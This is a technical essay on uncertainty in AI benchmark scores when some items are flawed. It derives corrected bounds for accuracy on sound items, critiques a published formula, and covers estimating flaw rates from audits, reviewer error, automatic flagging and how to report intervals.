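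### Bounds when α and q are known only within limits

More often, an analyst can say only that α lies between α_min and α_max, and q between q_min and q_max. (An audit of some of the items can supply limits on α.) In their equation 5, Zheng and colleagues give these bounds for p:

from (μ̂ − α_max q_max)/(1−α_max) to (μ̂ − α_min q_min)/(1−α_min)

Their equation 11 adds sampling error by using the lower end of the interval for μ in the first expression and the upper end in the second. They call both results conservative and advise reporting p with equation 11.

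Equation 5 fails on the appendix's own example, where the score is 0.782, α is between 0 and 0.06, and q is between 0 and 0.5. The equation gives a lower bound of (0.782 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.80 and an upper bound of 0.782. No value of p satisfies both bounds, although the true value of 0.80 is consistent with every assumption.

To find the right bounds, consider how p = (μ − αq)/(1−α) changes when one of the two unknowns changes. Its derivative with respect to q is

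−α/(1−α)

which is never positive. For a given score, more success on flawed items leaves less for the sound ones, so the lower bound needs q_max and the upper bound needs q_min. This much is right in the printed formula. The derivative with respect to α is

(μ − q)/(1−α)²

and its sign depends on whether μ is larger than q. If the model does worse on flawed items than its overall score, these items pull the score down, and a larger flawed share implies a higher p. If it does better on them, a larger share implies a lower p. The printed formula always uses α_max for the lower bound and α_min for the upper one, as if flawed items could only raise a score.

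The table gives the right choices.

| Score | Values for the lower bound | Values for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Above q_max | α_min, q_max | α_max, q_min |
| Between q_min and q_max | α_max, q_max | α_max, q_min |
| Below q_min | α_max, q_max | α_min, q_min |

The score of 0.782 is above q_max, so the first row applies. The lower bound uses α = 0, so it equals the score, 0.782. The upper bound uses α = 0.06 and q = 0, which gives 0.782/0.94, or 0.832. Accuracy on the sound items is therefore between 78.2% and 83.2%, before any allowance for sampling error.

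To include sampling error, the analyst calculates the lower bound for p from the lower end of the interval for μ, and the upper bound from the upper end. The analyst chooses α for each bound by comparing that end with the relevant limit on q. If α and q are within their limits, the bounds contain p whenever the interval contains μ, so their coverage is at least as high as the interval's. With 500 items, the interval for μ runs from 0.746 to 0.818, and the bounds for p are 0.746 and 0.870. With 10,000 items, the bounds for p narrow to 0.774 and 0.841. The remaining width is mostly due to uncertainty about α and q, which more items of the same kind can't reduce.

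Equation 11 gives an interval of 0.761 to 0.818 for the same 500 items. This looks reasonable, so the mistake is harder to notice than in equation 5. But if the model fails all the flawed items and they make up 6% of the benchmark, p is 0.832, and under a random split the interval from equation 11 contains p only about 21% of the time. Adding items makes the problem worse, and at a score of 78.2% the interval is empty on any benchmark with more than about 8,600 items.

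The printed formula is correct in the last row of the table, where the score is below q_min. A score could be that low if the flawed items had tests that accept nearly anything. With q between 0.9 and 1, α between 0 and 0.06 and a score of 0.782, the formula correctly gives 0.768 to 0.782. The formula is also correct when α is known exactly and only q is uncertain, because α_min then equals α_max.

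In the middle row, the printed lower bound is correct but the upper bound is too low. In the first row both are wrong, and the result is always empty if α_min is zero. A positive α_min can hide the error. With α between 0.04 and 0.06 in the example, equation 5 gives 0.800 to 0.815, but the correct bounds are 0.794 and 0.832.

The first row is the usual case, since most models in use do better on sound items than on broken ones. Zheng and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in October 2025, with the incorrect formulas as equations 3 and 9. The revised version of February 2026 has the same formulas with different equation numbers.

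### When nothing is known about q

If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the score lies between the two limits and the middle row of the table applies. The bounds for p become

(μ̂ − α_max)/(1−α_max) and μ̂/(1−α_max)

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off. The lower bound describes a model that passed every flawed item, and the upper bound a model that failed them all. With α_max = 0.06 and a score of 78.2%, they are 76.8% and 83.2%. Knowing that q is at most 0.5 would therefore raise the lower bound by 1.4 points and leave the upper one unchanged. With sampling error for 500 items, the range is 73.0% to 87.0%.

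Economists derived these bounds in the 1990s for any data in which a limited share of the observations may be wrong. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, argued that estimating such bounds is more natural than seeking a single best estimate of a quantity the data cannot determine. Their working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), proves that the bounds are tight, meaning that no narrower range is possible without further information. It does not cover confidence intervals for the bounds, so the allowance for sampling error is an addition to their result.

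The working paper illustrates the method with US household incomes in 1989. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, but up to 12.1% of households had not fully answered the survey, and the Census Bureau had filled in their incomes. Among the households that answered fully, the share below $30,000 was therefore between 44.8% and 58.6%. For all households the range was wider, from 39.4% to 63.6%, because those that did not answer fully might have had quite different incomes.

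For a benchmark, the narrower range is for accuracy on the sound items, and the wider range is for the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark if every flawed item were repaired. The wider range extends from μ̂ − α_max to μ̂ + α_max, or from 72.2% to 84.2% in the example. It is wider because the flawed items might be unusually hard or easy after repair. If flaws occur independently of difficulty, which Horowitz and Manski call contaminated sampling, the two accuracies are equal and the narrower range applies to both. This assumption is questionable for benchmarks, because question writers may well make more mistakes on harder problems.

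Both ranges become less informative as α_max grows. At a score of 78.2%, the upper bound for p reaches 100% once α_max is 21.8%. In one tier of FrontierMath, 42% of the problems have errors. With α_max at 42%, the same score would show only that p is at least 62.4%.

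## Estimating the flawed share from an audit

These corrections and bounds need a value or a limit for α. This usually comes from an audit, in which experts check some of the items for defects. An audit is still needed when the split is fixed, because the number of flawed items can be unknown.

A wrong value of α biases the corrected accuracy. Suppose 30% of the items are impossible and a model scores 63%, so its accuracy on sound items is 90%. An analyst who believes α is 25% will report 0.63/0.75, or 84%. This 6-point error is the same with 5,000 test items as with 500, and only auditing more items reduces it.

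### An interval for α

The simplest audit samples m of the n items on the list at random. If reviewers find x of them flawed, the estimate of α is x/m. This is an average of ones and zeros, like a score, so the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals apply.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a random spot-check with a binomial interval, but they don't calculate one for their own expert review, which found 2 invalid problems among 113. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that result runs from 0.2% to 6.2%, so the 6% in the appendix's example is near the top of the interval.

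If an audit of m items finds no flaws, the upper limit on the flawed share is still 1 − 0.025^(1/m), or roughly 3.7/m. For 113 items, that is 3.2%. Reviewers would have to check about 370 items without finding a flaw to bring the limit below 1%.

The binomial interval treats the audited items as draws from an unlimited supply, which is right if the target is the generator's long-run flawed share. If the target is the flawed share of this particular list, the hypergeometric distribution gives a narrower interval because the audited items are part of the list. Its upper end is the largest total number of flawed items for which an audit would have at least a 2.5% chance of finding x or fewer. Its lower end is the smallest total for which the chance of finding x or more is at least 2.5%.

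For UniCode's 492 problems, this interval runs from 2 to 28 flawed problems, or 0.4% to 5.7%. With 28 on the list, a random audit of 113 would find two or fewer 2.6% of the time, and with 29 it would do so 2.1% of the time. (Zheng and colleagues don't describe how they chose the 113 problems, and both intervals assume a random choice.)

When the counts are larger, a standard error is usually enough:

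standard error of α̂ = √(α(1−α)/m × (n−m)/(n−1))

The last factor is the finite population correction, which also applied to random subsamples.

### How the audit's error affects p

The derivative of p with respect to α, given earlier as (μ−q)/(1−α)², simplifies to

(p−q)/(1−α)

A one-point error in α therefore changes the corrected accuracy by this many points. The factor is 1.29 for a model with p = 0.90 and q = 0 on a benchmark with 30% impossible items, and 0.32 in UniCode's mild example.

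With 500 items and an audit of 113, the standard error of α̂ is 3.8 points in the harsher case. Multiplied by 1.29, this contributes an error of 4.9 points to p, three times the 1.6 points from the score under a fixed split. Without the finite population correction, the audit would contribute 5.5 points. In the mild example, the audit contributes 0.6 points and the score contributes 1.9.

Adding items increases the audit's share of the error. With 5,000 items in the harsher case, the score's contribution falls to 0.5 points, but an audit of 113 items contributes 5.5 points because it covers a much smaller fraction of the test. With the original 500 items, the reviewers would have to check about 365 to reduce the audit's contribution to 1.6 points.

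Bounds for p that combine an interval for μ with an interval for α can be wrong if either interval misses the true value. If each interval has 95% coverage, the bounds are guaranteed only 90% coverage. Using two 97.5% intervals raises the guaranteed coverage to 95%.

### Using the model's results on the audited items

The correction uses the audit only to estimate α, but the analyst also knows how the model did on each audited item. In the harsher example, about 79 of the 113 audited items are sound. Using only those 79 items, the model's accuracy estimates p with a standard error of 3.4 points, smaller than the corrected score's 5.1 points once the audit's error is included.

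A more precise method estimates the share of sound items separately among passed and failed items. The model passes 315 of the 500 items and fails 185. A random audit of 113 items would include about 71 passed items, all of them sound, and 42 failed ones, of which about 8 are sound. Scaling up to all 500 items gives 315 sound passes and about 35 sound failures, so the estimate of p is 315/350, or 90%, with a standard error of 3.0 points.

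The table compares the methods for an audit of 113 items out of 500, with standard errors in percentage points. The two rows for the corrected score assume the analyst knows q exactly, while the other two rows don't require q.

| Estimate of p | α = 0.30, p = 0.90, q = 0 | α = 0.06, p = 0.80, q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score, α known | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Corrected score, α from the audit | 5.1 | 2.0 |
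| Accuracy on the audited sound items | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Audit divided into passed and failed items | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Dividing the audit by result also helps the analyst decide which items reviewers should check. If the analyst could be sure that the model never passes a flawed item, checking 113 of the 185 failed items would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points. In practice, reviewers also have to check some passed items, because lenient tests may let the model pass flawed ones. They can check a larger share of failed items than of passed ones without biasing the estimate, as long as the items are chosen at random within each group and the analyst scales up each group separately.

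### What published audits found

Published flaw rates range from under 2% to well over half, partly because reviewers chose which items to check in very different ways. The last column of the table shows the number of flawed items the reviewers found as a share of the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | How chosen | Found flawed | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniCode | 113 | Not described | 2 | 0.4% |
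| UniCode | 115 | Every model failed them | 9 | 1.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | One model did not solve them consistently | 82 | 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | An automatic filter flagged them | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All problems | 147 | 42.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | All questions | 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | 45.7%, plus 27.6% uncertain |

Of the 115 UniCode problems that every model failed, 9 (7.8%) were invalid. This percentage is a poor estimate of α because models fail impossible problems, which are therefore concentrated in this group. The 9 problems make up 1.8% of the full list before the team removed them. That figure is a minimum, since the search excluded problems that at least one model passed, and some of those may also be flawed.

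The same applies to the best-known figure for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited had material flaws. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. But OpenAI had picked tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so α is at least 16.4%.

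Few of the other 362 tasks can be impossible, because o3 solved them reliably. Some could still have tests that accept an incomplete fix, and an audit that starts from failures will miss those tasks.

FrontierMath had a full review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in the June 2026 update. Together they make up 42% of the original problems (43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in the harder Tier 4). Some corrections may fix errors too small to change a result, so 42% could overstate α.

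A count of known errors is a poor guide to α until someone has checked the problems systematically. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded issues with two problems in that tier, but the June update corrected or removed 19. In May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and the human review that followed put the figure at 42%.

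Zhai and colleagues checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain, because the experts disagreed or the question needed knowledge that the reviewers lacked. A larger sample cannot remove that uncertainty. Not all of the revised questions had flaws that affect a score, since reviewers also examined the published explanation of each answer.

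The score gains after the repairs suggest a lower figure. The average gain overall was about a quarter of the average gain on questions with a wrong problem statement or answer. If both averages come from the same set of questions and the other questions contributed nothing to the gain, those flawed questions make up roughly a quarter of the set.

### Reviewers who miss flaws or disagree

Suppose reviewers recognize a share s of the flawed items and wrongly reject a share f of the sound ones. The audit then estimates

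sα + f(1−α)

instead of α. If they miss a fifth of the flaws in a benchmark with 30% impossible items and make no false accusations, the audit will average 24%. A score of 63% then gives a corrected accuracy of 83% instead of 90%. This 7-point error is larger than the sampling error of a 113-item audit, and checking the whole list would not reduce it.

False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. If 2% of the items are flawed and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones, the audit's estimate is about twice the true share. UniCode's reviewers were five experienced competitive programmers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on each problem, and they agreed 92.3% of the time. The 7.7% disagreement rate is over four times the share of problems finally judged invalid (1.8%), so the estimate of α must depend a good deal on how the team resolved disagreements.

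Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro gave estimates of the broken share that differed by almost 7 percentage points. OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks, then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgment, which led to 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were identified as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

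Neither count includes any flawed tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. Reviewing a random sample of those tasks would have given an estimate of how many the filter missed. If reviewers had checked 100 and found 5 flawed, the estimated number of flawed tasks would rise by about 22, and α by about 3 percentage points.

Two independent reviews can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 24 flaws, another finds 20, and 16 of these are the same, the first reviewer found 80% of the second reviewer's flaws. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all flaws, there are 24/0.8, or 30, in total. The two reviewers found 28 between them, so they missed about 2. This estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers are likely to miss a subtle flaw.

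### Automatic flagging

Automatic methods can search a whole benchmark cheaply, but the number of flagged items is not an estimate of α. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of cities, which should make the right answer obvious. They flagged a question if models still got it wrong. For 373 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, they could compare the flags with expert labels, which marked 9 questions as flawed. (That is 2.4%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 1.1% to 4.5%.)

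The method flagged two questions, both flawed, and missed the other seven flawed ones. Adding a language model that classified questions as clear or unclear raised the number of flags to 11, of which 4 were correct. The count of 11 is close to the true 9 only because the seven false alarms and five missed flaws mostly offset each other.

Rogan and Gladen's formula can correct a flag count for misses and false alarms, but estimating those error rates requires a large set of expert labels. With two of nine flaws found, the 95% interval for the method's recall, the share of flaws it finds, runs from 3% to 60%. Even with no false alarms, the true number of flaws could be from 1.7 to 36 times the number flagged.

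Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong", a sign that the answer key may be at fault. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, so the method is very good at finding items for people to check.

Land and Bikel's indicator missed over 40% of the flawed items. It was positive for 874 of 19,164 items, and 81% of these, or about 710, were mislabeled or had no single best answer. Only 3% of the remaining items were flawed, but there were so many of them that this comes to about 550 items. These figures depend on reference labels that another language model assigned.

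Language models that judge items directly can have the opposite problem and report too many flaws. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a 19-rule guide to writing exam questions. On questions from student exams, human reviewers had found violations in 7% to 8% of cases. GPT-5's accuracy and error figures imply that it reported violations in about 13%. Its accuracy was 87%, whereas a judge that never reported a violation would have reached 93%.

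For most of their other tests, Balepur and colleagues deliberately selected similar numbers of items that GPT-5 had and had not flagged, because a random sample might contain few examples of rare flaws. This is a sensible way to test a judge, but the share of flawed items in such a sample estimates α only if the analyst weights the groups by their true sizes. Breaking a writing rule is also much less serious than having a wrong answer key. According to the tool, every question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke at least two of the rules, but that does not mean α is 100%.

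### Estimating q

The direct estimate of q is the model's success rate on the items that reviewers found flawed, but a small audit yields few such items. If a model had passed one of the two invalid problems in UniCode's expert review, the estimate of q would be 50%, with an interval from 1% to 99%. In the harsher example, an audit of 113 items yields about 34 flawed ones. If the model fails all of them, q could still be as high as 10%, which would lower the corrected accuracy from 90% to about 86%.

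The flawed items must also come from an audit that chose items without regard to the model's results. The 9 invalid problems that UniCode's team removed don't meet this condition, so they are not evidence that q is zero.

Zheng and colleagues suggest using the pass rate of null models, such as trivial programs, as an upper limit on q. A trivial program passes only if the tests accept almost anything, but a capable model can also pass with an incomplete repair or with details remembered from training. In these cases the null model's pass rate is closer to a minimum for q than a maximum. If all 31 of the nearly impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT‑5.2 solved are among the 82 flawed ones, its success rate on the flawed tasks was 38%, far above what a trivial program could achieve.

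A null model can err in the other direction on a multiple-choice question with a wrong key. Random guessing among four options matches the key 25% of the time, but a strong model that usually picks the right answer will match it less often.

The score itself sometimes gives a minimum for q. Since p cannot exceed 100%, the points earned on flawed items must make up any excess over the sound share:

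q ≥ [μ − (1−α)]/α

The best pass rate OpenAI reports for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%. Ignoring sampling error, a model with that rate must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks if 27.4% of all tasks are broken, and at least 42% if 34.1% are.

Land and Bikel found that q can differ widely between models. On preference benchmarks, reward models, which score other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 38% of the time on average, but one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78%. The search for bad labels relied on disagreement between models and the answer key, so items with a low q were probably overrepresented. This selection bias can't easily explain the gap between one reward model and the rest, which Land and Bikel attribute to contaminated training data or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

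## Reporting a score with its confidence bounds

Most papers that introduce a benchmark report scores with no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. Other works often repeat this figure secondhand, usually as the share of papers that ran any statistical test, which is slightly narrower than the paper's first definition.

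The papers came from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is also approximate, because when two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the review, only 17.1% of the benchmarks had any items drawn at random from a defined set of tasks, which is how the i.i.d. formula assumes the items were chosen.

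Companies now print error bars more often, but readers can't always tell what the bars mean. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, gives several examples. Scale AI printed its scores with a plus-or-minus figure labelled only as a "range" on its leaderboard. Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. Anthropic described some bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could mean a standard error or an interval. Taken literally, the phrase also implies that the bars show only how much a model's answers vary on a fixed list of problems.

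If o4-mini's UniCode score at the medium setting has an unlabelled error bar of a little over two points, the bar could be either one standard error for problems of this kind in general (2.1 points) or the 95% margin for the fixed list of 492 problems (2.4 points).

A clear label for a confidence interval can be short. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains in one line that its intervals come from resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts.

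### The argument over error bars

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. The checklist's single question about error bars in 2021 had grown into a paragraph of instructions by 2024 (Recht, 2025, *Standard error of what now*). *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reproduces much the same wording. Under these instructions, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may use bars of one standard error if they say so.

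Recht considers these rules arbitrary and points out that nobody has shown they improve papers. On a benchmark of 15 questions, he would rather look at the answers. This is good advice for a benchmark that small, and reading the answers may also expose a faulty question, which an interval can't do. But if one model solves 12 of the 15 and another solves 10, reading the answers won't show which is better in general. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 15 runs from 55% to 93%.

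In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, Gelman (2025) dislikes the checklist as much as Recht does but thinks new statistical ideas can still help research on language models. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, Hullman (2025) asks what critics would replace the checklist with when readers can't even tell what the error bars represent.

A commenter on Hullman's post objects that error bars show only sampling error, so printing them precisely creates a false appearance of rigor if systematic error is larger. This objection applies directly to flawed items. It seems right to me about error bars on their own, but an analyst can answer it by printing bounds for p next to them.

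### Standard errors or confidence intervals

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions and, where relevant, the number of clusters. Arawjo wants error bars to show 95% intervals, because people tend to assume that a bar almost certainly contains the true value. A bar of one standard error on either side contains it only about two thirds of the time, as the University of Edinburgh course notes *Error bars* also explain.

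The two recommendations are compatible, since Miller's concerns tables and Arawjo's concerns charts. Arawjo wants papers to report standard errors too. The standard error is more convenient in a table because readers can use it in further calculations, while a labelled 95% interval is safer in a chart, where most people judge by eye. Arawjo also suggests bars that are solid up to the 95% limits and fade toward the 99.9% limits, so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a sharp boundary.

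Error bars are a poor way to compare two models, whether they show one standard error or a 95% interval. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and their bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. If they show 95% intervals, the figure is 0.6%. Both calculations treat the scores as independent, which is wrong when the models attempt the same items. Researchers who claim one model is better should therefore report the difference with its own paired interval. Miller suggests also reporting the correlation between the models' item scores, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error from the models' separate standard errors.

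UniCode's leaderboard shows why this would help. Its top two models scored 70.3% and 67.7%, with i.i.d. standard errors of 2.1 points each. The 2.6-point lead is statistically significant only if the correlation between their results is above about 0.8. Zheng and colleagues report neither standard errors nor correlations in the leaderboard, so readers can't check whether the lead is significant.

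### A reporting procedure

NIST asks evaluators to say whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions in general. Wang names three kinds of noise that an interval can cover. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers, data noise comes from the choice of questions, and total noise is both together.

The target also depends on how people will use the model. In a July 2026 simulation, the job-search company Indeed tested intervals for a model whose single answers were right 70% of the time. One method took the most common of three answers to each question, and its 95% intervals contained 70% in only 6.7% of trials because they estimated the accuracy of the vote, which differs from that of a single answer. With two possible labels and independent answers, a vote of three would be right 78% of the time.

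A report should state whether the number of flawed items is fixed or random, or that this is unknown. If it is unknown, the i.i.d. formula is the sensible choice, since it gives an interval that is the right width for a random split and too wide for a fixed one.

**Choose the standard error.** The table matches it to the claim.

| Claim | Standard error | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on items of this kind, random or unknown split | i.i.d. formula | Score and number of items |
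| Accuracy on new versions with the same number of flawed items | Fixed-split formula | Labels, or estimates of α and q |
| Accuracy on this exact list | Attempt variation only | At least two attempts per item |
| One model is better than another | Paired differences | Both models' results on each item |

If each item has several attempts, the analyst should first average the scores within each item, then use the variation between those averages in the first row. The same general formula applies to partial credit. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for scores of 0 or 1 even when scores were fractional, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

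The Wilson interval is a good default because it works on small benchmarks and for scores near 100%. In other cases it hardly differs from the usual normal-approximation interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is better if the report needs guaranteed coverage and the items are independent.

If items share a source, the analyst can allow for the clustering with a clustered standard error or a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Repeated attempts at one item also form a group. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions and five answers to each, resampling whole questions gave 95.2% coverage. Also resampling the answers within each chosen question raised coverage to 98.9% and made the intervals 31% wider, because it roughly double-counted the variation in answers. METR's method also resamples attempts, but this widens the intervals less when success rates differ greatly between tasks.

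The report should give bounds for p, state the assumed limits on α and q next to them, and explain where those limits came from.

### A complete report for UniCode

The published results for UniCode are enough to work through an example. The top model in 2025, o4-mini at its high setting, scored 70.3% on 492 problems. This example illustrates the method and doesn't measure what current models can do.

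o4-mini itself wrote the problems, and Zheng and colleagues dropped those that every baseline model solved. The score therefore estimates accuracy on problems that this pipeline would produce and keep, which may differ a good deal from accuracy on programming problems in general. The number of flawed problems was left to chance, so the split is random.

The i.i.d. standard error is √(0.703 × 0.297 / 492), or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval for μ runs from 66.3% to 74.3%. The Wilson interval is almost the same, from 66.1% to 74.2%.

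For α, the expert review found 2 invalid problems among 113. If more than 6% of the pipeline's problems were flawed, a random audit of that size would find two or fewer at most 3.1% of the time. A limit of 6% therefore has about 97% confidence. (The one-sided 95% limit is 5.5%, and the 97.5% limit is 6.2%.) With no assumption about q, the bounds for p are

(0.663 − 0.06)/0.94 = 64% and 0.743/0.94 = 79%

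The interval for μ can fail 5% of the time and the limit on α 3.1% of the time. In the worst case these failures never coincide, so the joint confidence is at least 91.9%. This bound doesn't require the two results to be independent, so it holds even though the audited problems are part of the benchmark.

A paper could then print this:

> o4-mini (high) scored 70.3% on 492 generated problems, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for problems generated and filtered in the same way is 66.3% to 74.3%. An audit found 2 of 113 problems invalid. If at most 6% of such problems are flawed, accuracy on sound problems is between 64% and 79%, whatever the success rate on flawed ones, with joint confidence of at least 92%.

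The matching table row would be:

| Model | Problems | Score (SE) | 95% interval for μ | Limits on α | Limits on q | Bounds for p | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 492 | 70.3% (2.1) | 66.3–74.3% | 0–6% | 0–100% | 64–79% | ≥ 92% |

The bounds for p are almost twice as wide as the interval for μ, even though few of the problems are likely to be flawed. The next table shows the bounds under other assumptions.

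| Change | Bounds for p |
|---|---|
| None | 64.1–79.1% |
| q is at most 50% | 66.3–79.1% |
| Joint confidence raised to 95% | 63.4–79.9% |
| Standard error 14% larger because of shared seed problems | 63.5–79.7% |
| Target is this list of 492 problems only | 66.0–77.1% |
| Limit on α doubled to 12% | 61.7–84.5% |

The third row uses a 97.5% interval for μ and the 6.2% limit on α to reach 95% joint confidence. The fourth row shows the result if the problems came in pairs from the same seed, with a correlation of 0.3 between the results in each pair. The fifth row uses the variation between attempts from o4-mini's medium setting and the limit of 28 flawed problems on the list.

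The last row may matter most. The experts traced the few invalid problems mainly to ambiguous output specifications, which a reader can spot in the problem statement. Faulty hidden tests are harder to find by reading. Tests from the same pipeline rejected 5.5% of correct programs on problems with known solutions, so the audit may have missed some flaws.

### UniCode's own safeguards

Zheng and colleagues recommend the audits, trivial programs and tag-by-tag corrections described earlier as safeguards against flawed items. They also want papers to report the corrected estimate, an interval that allows for flawed items, and a range of results under different assumptions.

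This list offers more than most benchmark papers do, and its advice to show a range of assumptions is especially good. But for the bounds it refers readers to equation 11, which is faulty and here gives an upper limit of 74.3% instead of 79.1%. It also leaves out clusters and comparisons between models.

### When the plain i.i.d. interval is enough

The advantage of the plain i.i.d. interval is that anyone can calculate it from a score and the number of items, without labels or item-by-item results. The same calculation works for every benchmark, including those published without error bars.

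For example, Zheng and colleagues checked whether models do better on problems they wrote themselves. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.6% on 104 of its own problems and 56.6% on o4-mini's problems. They attribute the gap to stylistic preferences, partly because a similar gap appeared on another benchmark. But the standard error of the 5-point difference, which can be calculated from the published table, is about 5.3 points, so the gap may be due to chance alone.

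I would print the plain interval in every results table, but not on its own when there is evidence of flawed items or clusters. It describes only μ, but readers will take it for an interval around the model's real ability. It can also be much too narrow when items share a source.

Its extra width under a fixed split is often harmless. For a score above 50%, the excess is greatest if the model fails every flawed item, and the i.i.d. standard error is then larger than the fixed-split one by a factor of

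1 / √(1 − αμ/((1−α)(1−μ)))

For UniCode's top model, with 6% flawed problems, the factor is 1.09, so labelling every problem could narrow the interval by only about 8%. At a score of 95% with 4% flawed items, the factor is 2.2, and using the i.i.d. formula would widen the interval as much as discarding almost four fifths of the items.

The loss can be just as large without flawed items when each question is attempted repeatedly. In Indeed's simulation with five answers per question, an interval based on the variation of a single answer was 12.7 points wide, compared with 5.9 points for one that used all five properly. The first method would have needed about 4.6 times as many questions to match the narrower interval. The loss would be smaller on most real benchmarks, because the simulated questions differed little in difficulty and repetition therefore narrowed the interval more than usual.
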